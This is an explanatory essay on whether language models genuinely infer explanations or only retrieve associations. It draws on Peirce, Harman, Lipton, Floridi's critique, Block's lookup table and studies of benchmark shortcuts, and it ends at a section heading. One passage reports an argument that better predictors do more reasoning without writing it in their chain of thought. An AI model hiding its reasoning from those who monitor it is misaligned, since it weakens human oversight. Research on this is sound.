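# What counts as genuine abductive reasoning in a language model, as opposed to associative retrieval

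## Abduction, association and how a language model produces an answer

Abduction is reasoning from observations to a hypothesis that would explain them. A doctor reasons this way when inferring an illness from symptoms, as does someone who sees a wet lawn in the morning and concludes that it rained overnight. Large language models also produce explanations of this sort, often good ones, but their training text contains a vast number of explanations that people had already written alongside descriptions of what they were explaining. When a model writes "it rained", it may have worked out what would account for the wet lawn, or it may have reproduced the words that usually follow mentions of wet lawns, and the answer would read the same in both cases.

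### Abduction

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) coined the term. In *Lowell Lecture VII* (1903) he began from expectation. When a thing turns out as we expected, we learn nothing new. When it surprises us, "our habits of thinking are deranged", and we want an idea that will tie the surprise to what we already know. Abduction was Peirce's name for the reasoning by which we frame such an idea. In the same year he gave it the form that later writers usually quote, which runs roughly as follows:

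- Someone observes a surprising fact, C.
- If A were true, C would be a matter of course.
- So there is reason to suspect that A is true.

Let C be the wet lawn and A be overnight rain. The conclusion can hardly be more than a suspicion, because a sprinkler that ran all night would also make the wet lawn a matter of course. *Abductive Reasoning in Science* (Dellsén, 2024) gives an example from the history of chemistry. A burning object goes out in a vacuum. Lavoisier's theory that burning things combine with oxygen predicts this. So does the older theory that they release a substance called phlogiston into the air, since a vacuum contains no air to take it up. Peirce's schema supports both theories, even though they contradict each other.

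The schema also doesn't explain where A comes from. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* recounts, Harry Frankfurt noticed in 1958 that A already appears in the second line. Anyone who follows the steps has thought of rain before reaching the end, so the steps cannot be what produced that thought. Frankfurt also tried reading the schema as a filter that selects hypotheses worth testing, but rejected this because infinitely many hypotheses might account for any given fact. *Peirce on Abduction* replies that a hypothesis can entail a fact without explaining it satisfactorily, so the filter might still pass only a few. Frankfurt's first point also applies to testing language models. If the question already mentions rain, a model that agrees that rain would account for the lawn has given no evidence that it can come up with hypotheses.

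Gilbert Harman's 1965 paper, which introduced the phrase "inference to the best explanation", addressed the other half of the problem, choosing among hypotheses. Harman held that explaining the evidence is not enough to justify believing a hypothesis, because several hypotheses will usually explain it and one must be able to reject the others. The premise must therefore be comparative, for example that rain would explain wet grass better than any other hypothesis would. Harman listed simplicity, plausibility, the amount explained and freedom from ad hoc additions as grounds for judging one explanation better, but declined to discuss them further. The best explanation of the same observation can also change with the surrounding evidence, and wet grass is a stock illustration. According to Information Philosopher's *Inference to the Best Explanation*, rain is probably the best explanation in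 New England, but an automatic sprinkler may be a better one in Arizona at the height of the dry season, especially if the street beside the grass is dry.

On Peter Lipton's account, as Dellsén describes it, a reasoner first generates a limited set of competing explanations and then infers the best of them. The first stage corresponds roughly to Peirce's abduction and the second to Harman's. Lipton (2000), in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, added that the best explanation must also be good enough, since scientists sometimes consider every available hypothesis and accept none. Without that condition, someone who had thought only of rain and dew would have to believe in one or the other. Even with it, the true explanation may be one that nobody thought of, an objection known as underconsideration.

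"Abduction" has a weak sense, producing hypotheses that would explain the evidence, and a strong sense, accepting one of them because it explains the evidence better than its rivals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) treats the weak sense as the historical one and the strong sense as the usual modern one. The term is also ambiguous in research on language models. *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of that research, found that some experimenters give models a fixed list of explanations to choose from, while others ask for an explanation from scratch, and both call the task abduction. A model could do well at one task and badly at the other. The survey also warns that higher accuracy on such tests does not necessarily mean genuine explanatory inference.

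Philosophers usually compare abduction with deduction and induction. In a deduction, the premises guarantee the conclusion. For example, if the lawn gets wet whenever the sprinkler runs, and the sprinkler ran, then the lawn got wet. Induction, in the narrow sense that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adopts, relies only on observed frequencies. If it had rained before nine out of ten wet mornings, and the lawn is wet this morning, then it probably rained. An abduction can reach the same conclusion and use the same frequencies, but it also relies on the fact that rain would explain the wet lawn.

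Abduction and association respond differently to new information. An added premise can undermine a conclusion reached by either, though it can't invalidate a valid deduction. For example, two people might infer from a wet lawn that it rained, then learn that the street is dry. The person who suspected rain because it would explain the lawn has an immediate reason to doubt it, since rain would have wetted the street as well. Someone who has only counted how often it rained on mornings with a wet lawn can't use the new fact until they have also counted mornings with a wet lawn and a dry street.

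### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of adjustable numbers that start out random. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes how pre-training, the first phase of training, adjusts them. The model receives a stretch of real text and predicts each token from the ones before it. An algorithm scores each prediction by its surprisal, −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gives "rained" a probability of one half after "The lawn is wet because it", the surprisal is 1 bit. If the probability is one sixteenth, the surprisal is 4 bits. The algorithm averages these scores over the stretch and changes the weights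 slightly to make that text more probable. Repeating this over an enormous body of text produces what developers call a base model.

Newer methods have added to this procedure without replacing it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes the other techniques of modern AI as mostly ways of harnessing what training a predictor on a very large corpus produces. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) takes OpenAI's figures for how well its base models predict unseen computer code as evidence that this kind of training still produces gains. The figures run up to GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest models of late 2026.

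The surprisal score contains no term for explanation, and any regularity that makes the next token easier to predict will lower it. In a related result, Pass (2026) proved in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* that any next-token predictor can be used to construct an algorithm that compresses data while preserving its order, and any such algorithm can be used to construct a predictor, with almost no loss either way. Both shallow and deep regularities help compression. Associating wet lawns with rain saves some bits. A working representation of what rain and sprinklers do to lawns and streets would save more, for instance on a detective story in which the dry street is the clue. The training objective therefore gives good reason to expect shallow associations in a model, but no reason to rule out deeper representations.

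The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the main methods developers use to refine a base model after pre-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains further on a chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, and training rewards the desirable ones. These may be the outputs people prefer or, in mathematics and programming, those that pass an automatic check. A reward for a correct final answer is the same whether the model worked the answer out or had it stored.

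When someone asks a trained model a question, the model computes probabilities for the next token, a program selects a token and appends it to the text, and the cycle repeats. Many recent models write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Each prediction depends on all the text so far, so a rival explanation in the chain of thought can affect which explanation the model finally gives.

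The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with a riddle and responses adapted from real models. The riddle describes something dark in the morning light that lives up high until someone grinds it and stays dry until it drowns. A model without a chain of thought answered "sugar cube" and then made each line fit, explaining that white sugar looks dark once it is in coffee. A model with a chain of thought went through the lines, proposed a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settled on the coffee bean. This looks much like Lipton's two stages, but the sentence where the model chooses is muddled. It calls the pencil and the candle good fits because being up high or drowned is not key to how they are made or used, which is a reason to reject them. Riddles also circulate with their answers attached, so the model could have remembered the right answer, and the list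 of candidates could have played no part in it. And a chain of thought need not contain all the reasoning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) argues that base models that predict text better also do more without writing their reasoning down.

### Three grades of association

Associative retrieval means producing an answer because it appeared with similar cues in training, whether or not it explains the case at hand. It covers mechanisms such as verbatim recall, template filling, and a learned link from a cue to its usual cause. These differ greatly in power, so a test that rules out the crudest may not rule out the others.

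Verbatim recall is the reproduction of a passage from the training text. If a children's quiz on the web asks why the grass is wet in the morning and gives rain as the answer, a model trained on that page can repeat it. Recall gives the right answer whenever the case is the one in the stored passage. But the grass might also be wet when no rain has fallen for three weeks, the street is dry, and a sprinkler is dripping in the middle of the lawn. If nobody has published that description, recall produces either no answer or the ending of the nearest passage, which is rain. Recall is also a practical problem for anyone who tests models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists data contamination, where a model has trained on the questions that an evaluation uses, among the reasons test results give limited insight into performance in real use.

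Template filling is more flexible. The model has absorbed a sentence frame, such as "the ___ is wet because it rained last night", and can complete it for lawns, cars and garden chairs that no training text described. Changing the nouns in a test question therefore will not expose template filling, but the dry day with the sprinkler will if rain is a fixed part of the frame. With a different frame, "someone must have left the ___ on", the model would get that case right too, by filling in the sprinkler mentioned in the question. If the question instead puts a garden lamp on the lawn, the same frame produces "someone must have left the lamp on", which does not explain the water.

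The learned link between a cue and its usual cause does not depend on particular wording. Descriptions of wet lawns, however phrased, raise the probability the model gives to rain, because the two so often occur together in the training text. This is close to induction in the narrow sense, except that the observations are passages of text rather than mornings, and it is right most of the time because rain is the common cause in many places. It also reaches further than induction does in science. Lipton observed that extrapolation, which he called "More of the Same", can take an astronomer from the red-shifted light of one star to the red-shifted light of another, but never to the hypothesis that the stars are receding, because recession is not among the things observed. A language model can get from red shift to recession by extrapolation, because astronomers have often written the two terms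 in the same sentence. A model's ability to name a hidden cause is therefore weak evidence of abduction, at least where the cause is well known.

A model that only links wet lawns to rain will fail the case of the dry day with a sprinkler in view. A model with many links can get it right without inferring anything, because text about wet lawns also links sprinklers and dry spells to the sprinkler explanation. Distinguishing such a model from one that infers requires a case where the familiar cues favour something other than the best explanation. One such case keeps the three dry weeks and the sprinkler, but the street, the neighbours' lawns and the roofs are also wet this morning. The familiar cues still favour the sprinkler, but no garden sprinkler wets a whole street, so a reasoner who looks for an explanation that would make all of these observations expected has to reject it and consider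 rain in the night.

Another way to distinguish abduction from association is to use problems in which one effect has two possible causes. Rain and sprinklers both go with wet lawns, so a purely associative system has no reason to lower its estimate that it rained when it learns that the sprinkler was running, and might even raise it. Someone trying to explain the wet lawn should lower that estimate, because the sprinkler already accounts for the water. This is called explaining away. Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, tested more than twenty models on problems of this kind about economics, sociology and the weather, and compared them with 48 undergraduates who had answered the same questions. When the students learned that the second cause was present, they lowered their estimate of the first by only about 10 points on a scale of 100. Most of the models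 lowered it by much more. Irrelevant text in the prompt weakened the effect in many models, and a chain of thought largely restored it.

Some of the prompts replaced every meaningful name with a random string of ten characters. No model has learned what usually causes "epfJBd0Kh8", so learned links between particular cues and causes cannot explain the answers to those prompts. Across all the experiments, most models explained away more strongly than the students did. Template filling is harder to rule out, because probability textbooks have long used rain and a sprinkler to teach this pattern, and a model could have learned its general form. Dettki and colleagues also told the models what the two causes were and that each could produce the effect independently, so the experiment tests how models weigh explanations they are given. The models tended to treat the stated causes as sufficient,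 while the students left more room for unmentioned causes.

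## The dispute over whether language models infer explanations at all

A sceptic can accept the results on explaining away and still deny that the models inferred anything. Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, defend that position. They grant that language models often produce good explanations. Their objection concerns how the models produce them, and it runs roughly as follows:

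1. The core of a language model is stochastic. Training extracts correlations from text, and the model then generates words from the resulting probabilities, without logical rules, deliberate testing of hypotheses or reference to a model of the world.
2. The explanatory form of the output comes from human writing. People constantly set out evidence in text and then explain it, so the model picks up the "because", the list of candidates and the verdict at the end.
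3. Nothing in the process checks an explanation against the truth. A model can offer a real illness or an invented one with equal assurance.
4. So the model does not perform abduction. Its output only looks abductive.

Floridi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks why a car might not start on a cold morning. The model suggests a weak battery, since batteries work less well in the cold, then thickened engine oil, and says that, based on the user's description, the battery is the most likely cause. A mechanic might say the same. In the view of Floridi and colleagues, the model has only strung together probable sentences about car trouble, and it ends with the most likely cause because people tend to do so in conversation. They add that models explain too readily, usually guessing where a person might ask for more information, a tendency they call over-abduction.

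Floridi and colleagues answer five objections, three of which come from people more sceptical than they are. Some critics think that any comparison with abduction is misguided, because models have no beliefs or understanding. Floridi and colleagues reply that they intend only an analogy, but a systematic one, since human reasoning has left its patterns in the training text. Others say that a system with no grasp of causes could resemble a human reasoner only in its wording. Floridi and colleagues concede much of this, agreeing that people who see smoke infer a real fire, while a model predicts the word "fire". But they add that the model has absorbed so many causal statements that it can also name fire when asked what caused the smoke, which is often enough to mimic causal reasoning. The third objection is that models often write incoherent explanations. Floridi and colleagues answer that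 the best models now do so much less, which they attribute to scale and broader training data.

One objection to Floridi and colleagues' argument is that models sometimes beat people at reasoning tests. They compare such a model to a student who has seen so many worked solutions that a new problem in the same format poses no difficulty. If the format changes slightly, they say, people can adapt but the model may fail. Part of their evidence is a test in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both several generations old by late 2026, often accepted fallacious arguments unless the prompt told them to be critical. The remaining objection is that the argument covers only models that work by completing tokens. Floridi and colleagues reply that GPT-5.1 still works this way, including when it writes hidden reasoning before its answer. They add that having to build an "abduction engine" into a later model would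 only confirm that current models lack one.

### What token prediction rules out

Using probabilities doesn't by itself disqualify a language model from inferring explanations. Floridi and colleagues mention Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of causes and effects with probabilities attached, and say that a network that computes the likeliest explanation of a patient's symptoms is effectively performing inference to the best explanation. Nobody supposes that the network understands illness, but it does contain explicit hypotheses, whereas a language model's output probabilities attach to tokens. It remains an open question whether anything in the computation that produces those tokens functions as a hypothesis, and the form of the output doesn't settle it.

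In *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues examine arguments of this type in general and point out that an account of how a model was built undermines an account of it as reasoning only if the two are incompatible. A neuroscientist might explain why someone picked up an umbrella by tracing signals between nerve cells, but few people would conclude that the person had not expected rain. "Predicting the next token" is also a very general description. Completing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is both predicting a token and a small exercise in logic, and a model trained to predict tokens might or might not learn the logic.

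*Language and Thought* (2025) argues that even a language model that answered by copying a stored passage would first have to choose one that suited the question, which is itself a very hard inference problem. Kempt and Lavie (2026) argue in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* that the success of language models shows that many reasoning tasks do not require the symbolic reasoning philosophers had treated as the standard. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) describes a language model as an implicit Markov kernel, a rule that assigns probabilities to what comes next given the current text. On this view, a model's "reasoning" is just inference under uncertainty, and researchers would do better to measure how well the model handles uncertainty.

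The wording of an explanation is still not evidence that a model inferred it. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that the two kinds of account sometimes compete, as with talk of conscious experience. A model trained on people's descriptions of their experiences could produce similar descriptions without having any experiences, so the training plausibly explains the words completely. The car battery verdict seems similar, since a model that had read enough motoring advice would write "the battery is most likely" whether or not it had weighed anything. Floridi and colleagues are right about that sentence, but their conclusion is about the whole process that led to it.

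Their premise about truth also asks for more than abduction requires. Abduction, as Peirce described it, ends in a suspicion that has yet to be tested. Floridi and colleagues adopt the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's distinction between a context of discovery, in which abduction supplies candidate hypotheses, and a context of justification, in which statistical testing assesses them. They then say that language models seem to perform only the discovery part, which by their own division is abduction. A detective who reads a case file and names a suspect has inferred an explanation before anyone has checked it, provided the choice of suspect depends on what is in the file. Training also includes some tests of truth, through automatic checks on answers in mathematics and programming, though most everyday explanations have no such check.

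### Whether a person would answer differently

The conversations in Floridi and colleagues' article illustrate what a model might say, and a person could have given any of the answers. In the car example, the user mentions only a cold morning, which would account for a weak battery and for thick oil equally well. Nothing in the "description" favours the battery, so the diagnosis can rest only on how often batteries are to blame. A mechanic answering the same question over the phone would also have to rely on that frequency.

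In another example, Alice finds Bob unconscious on the kitchen floor next to a spilt cup of coffee. The imagined model suggests that Bob either slipped on the coffee or fainted and dropped it, and favours slipping. Floridi and colleagues warn that this would be wrong if Bob had fainted because of diabetes. A careful investigator with the same two facts might also be wrong. As Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) argue in *How LLMs Might Think*, a mistaken conclusion doesn't show that no inference took place. A teacher who finds a bad step in a pupil's proof still takes the pupil to have made an inference, though a bad one.

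Stranger mistakes are also ambiguous evidence. In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash and the surgeon refuses to operate on the injured boy because "that boy is my son". The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Grzankowski and colleagues report that models kept giving this answer to altered versions in which the mother was the one who died, or in which the text stressed that the surgeon was a man. The models were probably retrieving the answer in that instance. But people make similar mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, they readily answer "two", although the story is about Noah. They give a learned answer before examining the question. Psychologists don't infer from this that people are unable to reason about the subject, and a single mistake of this kind can't show that a model is unable to do so.

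Floridi and colleagues' thesis is also compatible with almost any result. If a model explains something well, they can say it has learned the right patterns; if it explains badly, that the imitation has broken down; and if the next model does better, that it has learned more of the patterns. Results can't support a thesis that would have fit the opposite results equally well. Their claim about small changes of format can be tested, however, because it would be wrong if a model coped with such changes as well as people do.

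### What philosophers require of inference

One thought can cause another without any inference. Suppose a wet lawn reminds someone of a rainy wedding, and the memory leaves them feeling sure it rained last night. Seeing the lawn led them to believe it had rained, but they did not infer the rain from it. The philosopher Paul Boghossian proposed in 2014 that inference also requires the thinker to take the premises to support the conclusion, and to draw the conclusion for that reason. Philosophers call this the taking condition. It explains why we hold people responsible for reasoning badly, since taking one thing to support another is something they do.

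Critics object that the condition could lead to an infinite regress. If taking the premises to support the conclusion is a further belief, it looks like another premise, and the thinker would then have to take the enlarged set of premises to support the conclusion, and so on. The condition also seems too demanding for small children. In later work Boghossian allows that quick, effortless inferences seem to involve no state of taking, although an adult would be capable of one. The condition is even harder to apply to a language model. A model will readily write that a dry street counts against rain, but it may be repeating what people wrote in its training text, and the sentence may have had no influence on its answer.

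Some philosophers have therefore tried to define inference by how it works rather than by how the thinker understands it. In *Inferential transitions* (2018), Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum count a move from one representation to another as a basic inference if the representations have a sentence-like structure and a rule built into the system guides the move. The thinker need not be aware of the rule. This account suits deduction better than abduction, because the rules depend only on the form of the representations. A rule with the form of Peirce's schema would let the system conclude that a pipe burst as readily as that it rained, because the rule does not depend on the content that makes rain the better explanation.

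Cameron Buckner, whose account Gottlieb and colleagues also discuss, sees no sharp line between association and inference, and developed this view partly to allow for inference in animals. Lions seldom hunt giraffes, whose kicks are dangerous, but in one of Buckner's examples, lions in the Selous Game Reserve have learned that a giraffe stuck in a sandy riverbed is safe to attack. Buckner holds that a lioness makes a simple inference when she treats the same giraffe as deadly on hard ground and as prey in deep sand, because she judges that the present case resembles earlier ones.

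Telling inference from association is difficult in animals for the same reason it is in language models: success can fit both accounts. The lioness, who can't give her reasons, may have linked riverbeds with easy giraffes, or she may have grasped that trapped legs can't kick. To tell these apart, a researcher would want to see how she responds to a giraffe in a riverbed with a hard floor, and to another up to its knees in mud far from any river. She would have to be able to perceive these changes. Gottlieb and colleagues imagine a storm that leaves a layer of sand slightly too thin to hold a giraffe, so the lioness attacks and is kicked in the head. On Buckner's account, she has still made an inference, but from evidence that didn't show the sand was too thin. A language model can give reasons, but it learned to talk from people who were giving theirs, so its stated reasons are weaker evidence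 of inference than a person's would be.

### Associations and reasons

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Associationist Theories of Thought*, two mental states become associated because of something in a creature's history, and activating one then tends to activate the other. Mandelbaum (2014), in *Attitude, Inference, Association*, derived a test from this idea. Suppose someone has heard a bell before meals for years and now gets hungry at the sound. Ringing the bell repeatedly without serving food will weaken the association (extinction). If the association involves a good or bad feeling, pairing the bell with the opposite feeling can also change it (counterconditioning). Explaining to the person that there is no good reason to be hungry will not change it. Mandelbaum concludes that an attitude that changes in response to reasons isn't merely an association.

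Mandelbaum applied the test to implicit biases, the attitudes revealed in people's quick reactions, which most psychologists had taken to be associations. In an experiment by Gawronski and colleagues, participants learned to dislike a stranger in a photograph and then heard that this stranger disliked a second one. If bad feelings merely add up, participants should have disliked the second stranger, who had appeared alongside two negatives. Instead, they tended to like the second stranger, as if they had reasoned that the enemy of an enemy is a friend.

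In another experiment, Briñol and colleagues kept the associations nearly constant and varied the quality of the argument. Some participants read strong reasons for their university to hire more African American professors, such as that it would improve teaching without raising fees. Others read weak reasons, such as that it would make the university look trendy. Both texts mentioned African American professors equally often and favourably, but only the strong arguments improved scores on a test of implicit bias.

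Mandelbaum also distinguishes how a creature learns something from the kind of mental state that results. Someone can form a structured belief through repeated pairing, or a mere association from a single remark. Floridi and colleagues argue that because models learn from correlations in text, they only associate, but models could learn that way and still do more than associate.

Gottlieb and colleagues nevertheless use Mandelbaum's test to argue that language models, if they think at all, only associate. They consider the ways to change what a model does. Further pre-training resembles extinction. If a model has learned only the sentence "colorless green ideas sleep furiously", training it on all of Wikipedia will break the link between "sleep" and "furiously", because the two words hardly ever occur together there. Fine-tuning with human ratings resembles counterconditioning, since low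 scores discourage replies such as "that's a stupid question". Adjusting the randomness of the output affects everything the model writes and targets no particular link. They find chatting with the model especially tricky to classify, but judge that it is not rational persuasion.

The judgement about chatting matters most, because a user can give a model a reason during a conversation. The model's weights usually stay fixed during a conversation, so its stored links do not change. If a user mentions that the street is dry and the model switches its explanation for a wet lawn from rain to a sprinkler, it may have responded to the evidence or only followed another stored link. The two possibilities are easier to tell apart when the words stay the same but their relation changes, as in "the lawn is wet and the street is dry" and "the lawn is dry and the street is wet". A sprinkler explains the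 first but not the second.

A clear response to reasons would not rule out a role for association. Byrd (2019), in *What We Can and Can't Infer about Implicit Bias from Debiasing Experiments*, argues that if non-associative ways of changing implicit bias exist, they refute both the received associative view and its recent rival. Likewise, a language model may retrieve some candidate explanations and still compare them by how well they fit the evidence.

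### Block's lookup table

However well a system behaves, it is logically possible that it is only looking things up. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined programmers who list every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party always replies sensibly. When an examiner types a sentence, a machine searches the list for conversations that begin with it, picks one and prints the next line. It then repeats the search with the examiner's reply added. The machine would respond sensibly to anything, but Block held that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". Its replies show the programmers' intelligence, just as the moves of a player who secretly relays them between two chess grandmasters show the grandmasters' skill.

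Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing behind it. This gives Floridi and colleagues some support, because good explanations alone then can't prove that a model inferred them. But Block also said that a machine with general methods of learning and problem-solving would have an intelligence of its own, whoever had built it. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, defends even the lookup table. He argues that an automatic procedure could in principle turn an intelligent program into such a table, and that we would then have no obvious grounds for denying that the table is as intelligent as the original program.

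Block knew that the table would be absurdly large, and estimated that an hour's talk would need around 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. The reply was that logical possibility is enough to refute a definition of intelligence. Someone with an actual machine to assess can ask for physical possibility as well. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated how long a conversation a real table could cover. English speech carries roughly β = 16.7 bits of information per second, at 200 words a minute and 5 bits a word. The number of possible conversations lasting t seconds is therefore about 2^(βt), and a store of S bits runs out when

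t = log₂ S / β.

Shieber supposed that the machine filled the universe and stored one bit in every Planck volume, a cube about 10⁻³⁵ metres across. Its storage capacity S would then be about 2⁶¹⁰ bits, enough for about 37 seconds of conversation, or 27 if signals need time to cross the machine. At a more realistic density of a terabit per cubic centimetre, a machine a mile in radius could keep up a conversation for 5.6 seconds. By the same formula, a language model with a trillion weights of 16 bits each, used purely as a table, would run out in under three seconds.

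So a language model that converses sensibly for an hour on any topic a user raises can't be Block's machine. It could still have memorised a published test of a thousand questions, which takes very little storage. The calculation also doesn't rule out templates or learned links between cues and causes, because each of these covers many cases with little storage. Ruling them out requires unfamiliar questions and careful controls, and evidence from a model's internal activations can help when its behaviour doesn't settle the question.

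### Changing one thing at a time

The lioness, the experiments on implicit bias and the objection about changed formats all suggest the same working standard. A model infers an explanation to the extent that its answer changes as it should when someone alters the evidence, the rival explanations or the background, one at a time. The example of the car that won't start can illustrate all three kinds of change.

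If the user adds that the starter motor turns the engine over as fast as usual, the model should rate a weak battery and thick oil as less likely, since either would have slowed it, and a fault in the fuel supply or the ignition as more likely. Adding that the car is blue should not change the answer.

A tester can change the rival explanations by returning to the original question and adding that a neighbour borrowed the car last night and left the tank empty. The battery should then become a less likely cause, even though the user has said nothing new about it, because the empty tank would account for the problem (an effect called "explaining away"). If the user then remembers filling the tank this morning, the battery should become more likely again.

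The background is what the model assumes about how things work. The user might say that the car has an experimental battery that delivers more current the colder it gets. The morning is as cold as before and the car still won't start, but the cold is no longer a reason to suspect the battery, so the model should rank thick oil as the more likely cause. Motoring advice overwhelmingly links cold mornings with weak batteries, so the familiar association leads to a different answer from the better explanation.

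If a tester changed the fuel and the battery together, nobody could tell which had changed the answer. The test also needs irrelevant changes, such as a different colour, because otherwise a model that revises its explanation whenever it receives another sentence would look responsive to evidence. The tester should write down beforehand how each answer should change, because it is easy to justify whatever the model did afterwards.

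This standard doesn't require the model to take its premises to support its conclusion in Boghossian's sense, and a model that met it might still lack the understanding that Floridi and colleagues find missing. The standard also allows for degrees. The students who explained away too weakly were still reasoning about causes, and one lapse by a model should count no more than one lapse by a student. A model might respond correctly to every change in a case about cars but to hardly any in one about an unfamiliar machine. It would then be fair to say that the model infers explanations for cars but mostly retrieves its explanations of the other machine.

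## Ruling out recall and shortcuts

A model can respond correctly to a change in the evidence without inferring anything if it has stored an answer to the changed question, or if a surface feature of the wording, which researchers call a shortcut, points to the right answer. The usual tests of abduction are vulnerable to both problems because their questions and answers have been public for years and many of the questions are multiple-choice.

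### The standard benchmarks

A benchmark is a shared set of test questions that lets researchers compare models. Six that they have used for abduction, all published between 2020 and 2024, are:

- ART: the model reads two everyday observations and picks the hypothesis that better connects them, or writes one of its own.
- e-CARE: the model picks or explains causes in everyday situations.
- UNcommonsense: the model explains how an ordinary situation led to an unlikely outcome.
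- DDXPlus: the model reads a patient's findings and ranks a list of diseases, or names the likely ones unaided.
- True Detective: the model reads a long mystery with scattered clues and picks the solution.
- MuSR: the model reads long stories, including murder mysteries in which it must identify the culprit.

Salimi and colleagues ran eleven models on these benchmarks, from small open-weight models to GPT-5.4, with one fixed prompt for each task. These are the percentages of right answers when the models only had to choose among explanations:

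| Benchmark | GPT-5.4 | Best of the other ten | People (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ART | 87.2 | 87.2 | 91.4 |
| e-CARE | 88.0 | 87.4 | 92.0 |
| DDXPlus (right disease ranked first) | 79.8 | 75.2 | no figure |
| True Detective | 42.9 | 40.8 | 47.0 |
| MuSR murder mysteries | 60.8 | 68.0 | 92.1 |

The models came close to people on the short puzzles but did much worse on the long stories. People also find True Detective hard, though the best of them get more than 80% right.

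Producing an explanation was harder than choosing one in the medical task. GPT-5.4 put the right disease in its top three for 98.7% of patients when it ranked a given list, and for 63.0% when it had to name the diseases itself. Elsewhere the two tasks are difficult to compare, because Salimi and colleagues scored them differently. On ART, for instance, GPT-5.4's own explanations won 71.3% of comparisons with human ones, although it chose the right explanation less often than people do. The ranking of the models also depended on the measure. DeepSeek-V3.2's explanations on UNcommonsense were the most similar to the reference answers, but GPT-5.4's won far more direct comparisons.

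None of these scores shows how a model reached its answer, so Salimi and colleagues recommend grading the intermediate reasoning as well. That would help, but a model can also learn what good reasoning looks like from its training text. Another approach is to remove something the model would need to reason as intended and see whether it still succeeds.

### Answering without the question

In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four open-weight models the answer options, without the questions, from three general benchmarks: ARC (school science), MMLU (academic subjects) and HellaSwag (common sense). Without the question, a model should do no better than it would by always picking the most frequent answer letter. The models did significantly better than that in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, by as much as 33 percentage points. The largest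 gain was on HellaSwag, where Llama 2 chose correctly 58.5% of the time. People wrote the right answers in HellaSwag and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so differences in style may have revealed which answers were right.

The models might also have trained on the test. Balepur and colleagues checked for this by restoring the question and making the options useless, for example by printing the right answer four times or leaving all four options blank. Only a model that had memorised the correct letter could do well, and the models beat the baseline only once, and only slightly. This is good evidence that they had not memorised the letters. However, a model that had memorised the wording of a right answer without its letter would also do badly on this test, and could still recognise that answer among the original options.

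Some of the success seems to have involved abduction that nobody had set out to test. The four options are an observation, and a question that would make sense of all four is a hypothesis. Balepur and colleagues asked the models to write the missing question and then answer it. They examined 50 ARC items that Llama 2 got right in this way. In 43 of them, one of the options answered the question Llama 2 had written, and 42% of those 43 questions had the same meaning as the original. In a sample of 50 items that Llama 2 got wrong, none of its questions matched the original.

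In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) repeated the experiment with twelve newer models. GPT-5 answered 55.7% of ARC items correctly from the options alone. Balepur and colleagues also read the chains of thought of three models, which they treat only as soft evidence. When a model guessed at the missing question, its guess matched the original 83% of the time if it then answered correctly and 9% of the time if it did not. Models also recalled facts, eliminated false statements and sometimes relied on superficial cues, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. Superficial cues were more common when the model answered incorrectly.

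A model that scores well without seeing the questions hasn't necessarily used only shortcuts, but the items have failed to test what their author intended. The model may have worked out what the examiner must have asked, which is abduction about the examiner but not necessarily about the subject of the exam. *BenchMarker*, a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests (2026), looks for shortcuts by having three strong models answer each item without its question and taking a majority vote.

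Balepur, Desai and Rudinger give an example of a multiple-choice item that a shortcut solves. The question is which object would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat, and the options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly picked the engine because the other three belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which also demonstrates the reaction, the model picked the bottle as the odd one out and got the item wrong.

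An abduction item can fail in the same way. Suppose the observations are that Maya left her bicycle outside a café, and that an hour later it was gone and she walked home past the police station. The options are "someone stole the bicycle" and "the bicycle dissolved in the rain". Anyone can choose between those without reading the observations. The first fix is to replace the absurd option with "the bicycle got a flat tyre", which is as ordinary as a theft.

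That still leaves a link between police and stealing. The second repair adds a twin item with the same options, in which the bicycle was still there an hour later but Maya pushed it home past the police station. The flat tyre is now the better explanation. A model that looks only at the options, or that links police with theft, will give the same answer to both items and get exactly one right. If the tester gives credit only when both answers are correct, neither strategy scores. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger recommend paired items of this general kind, which researchers call Winograd pairs.

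### Familiar tasks under changed rules

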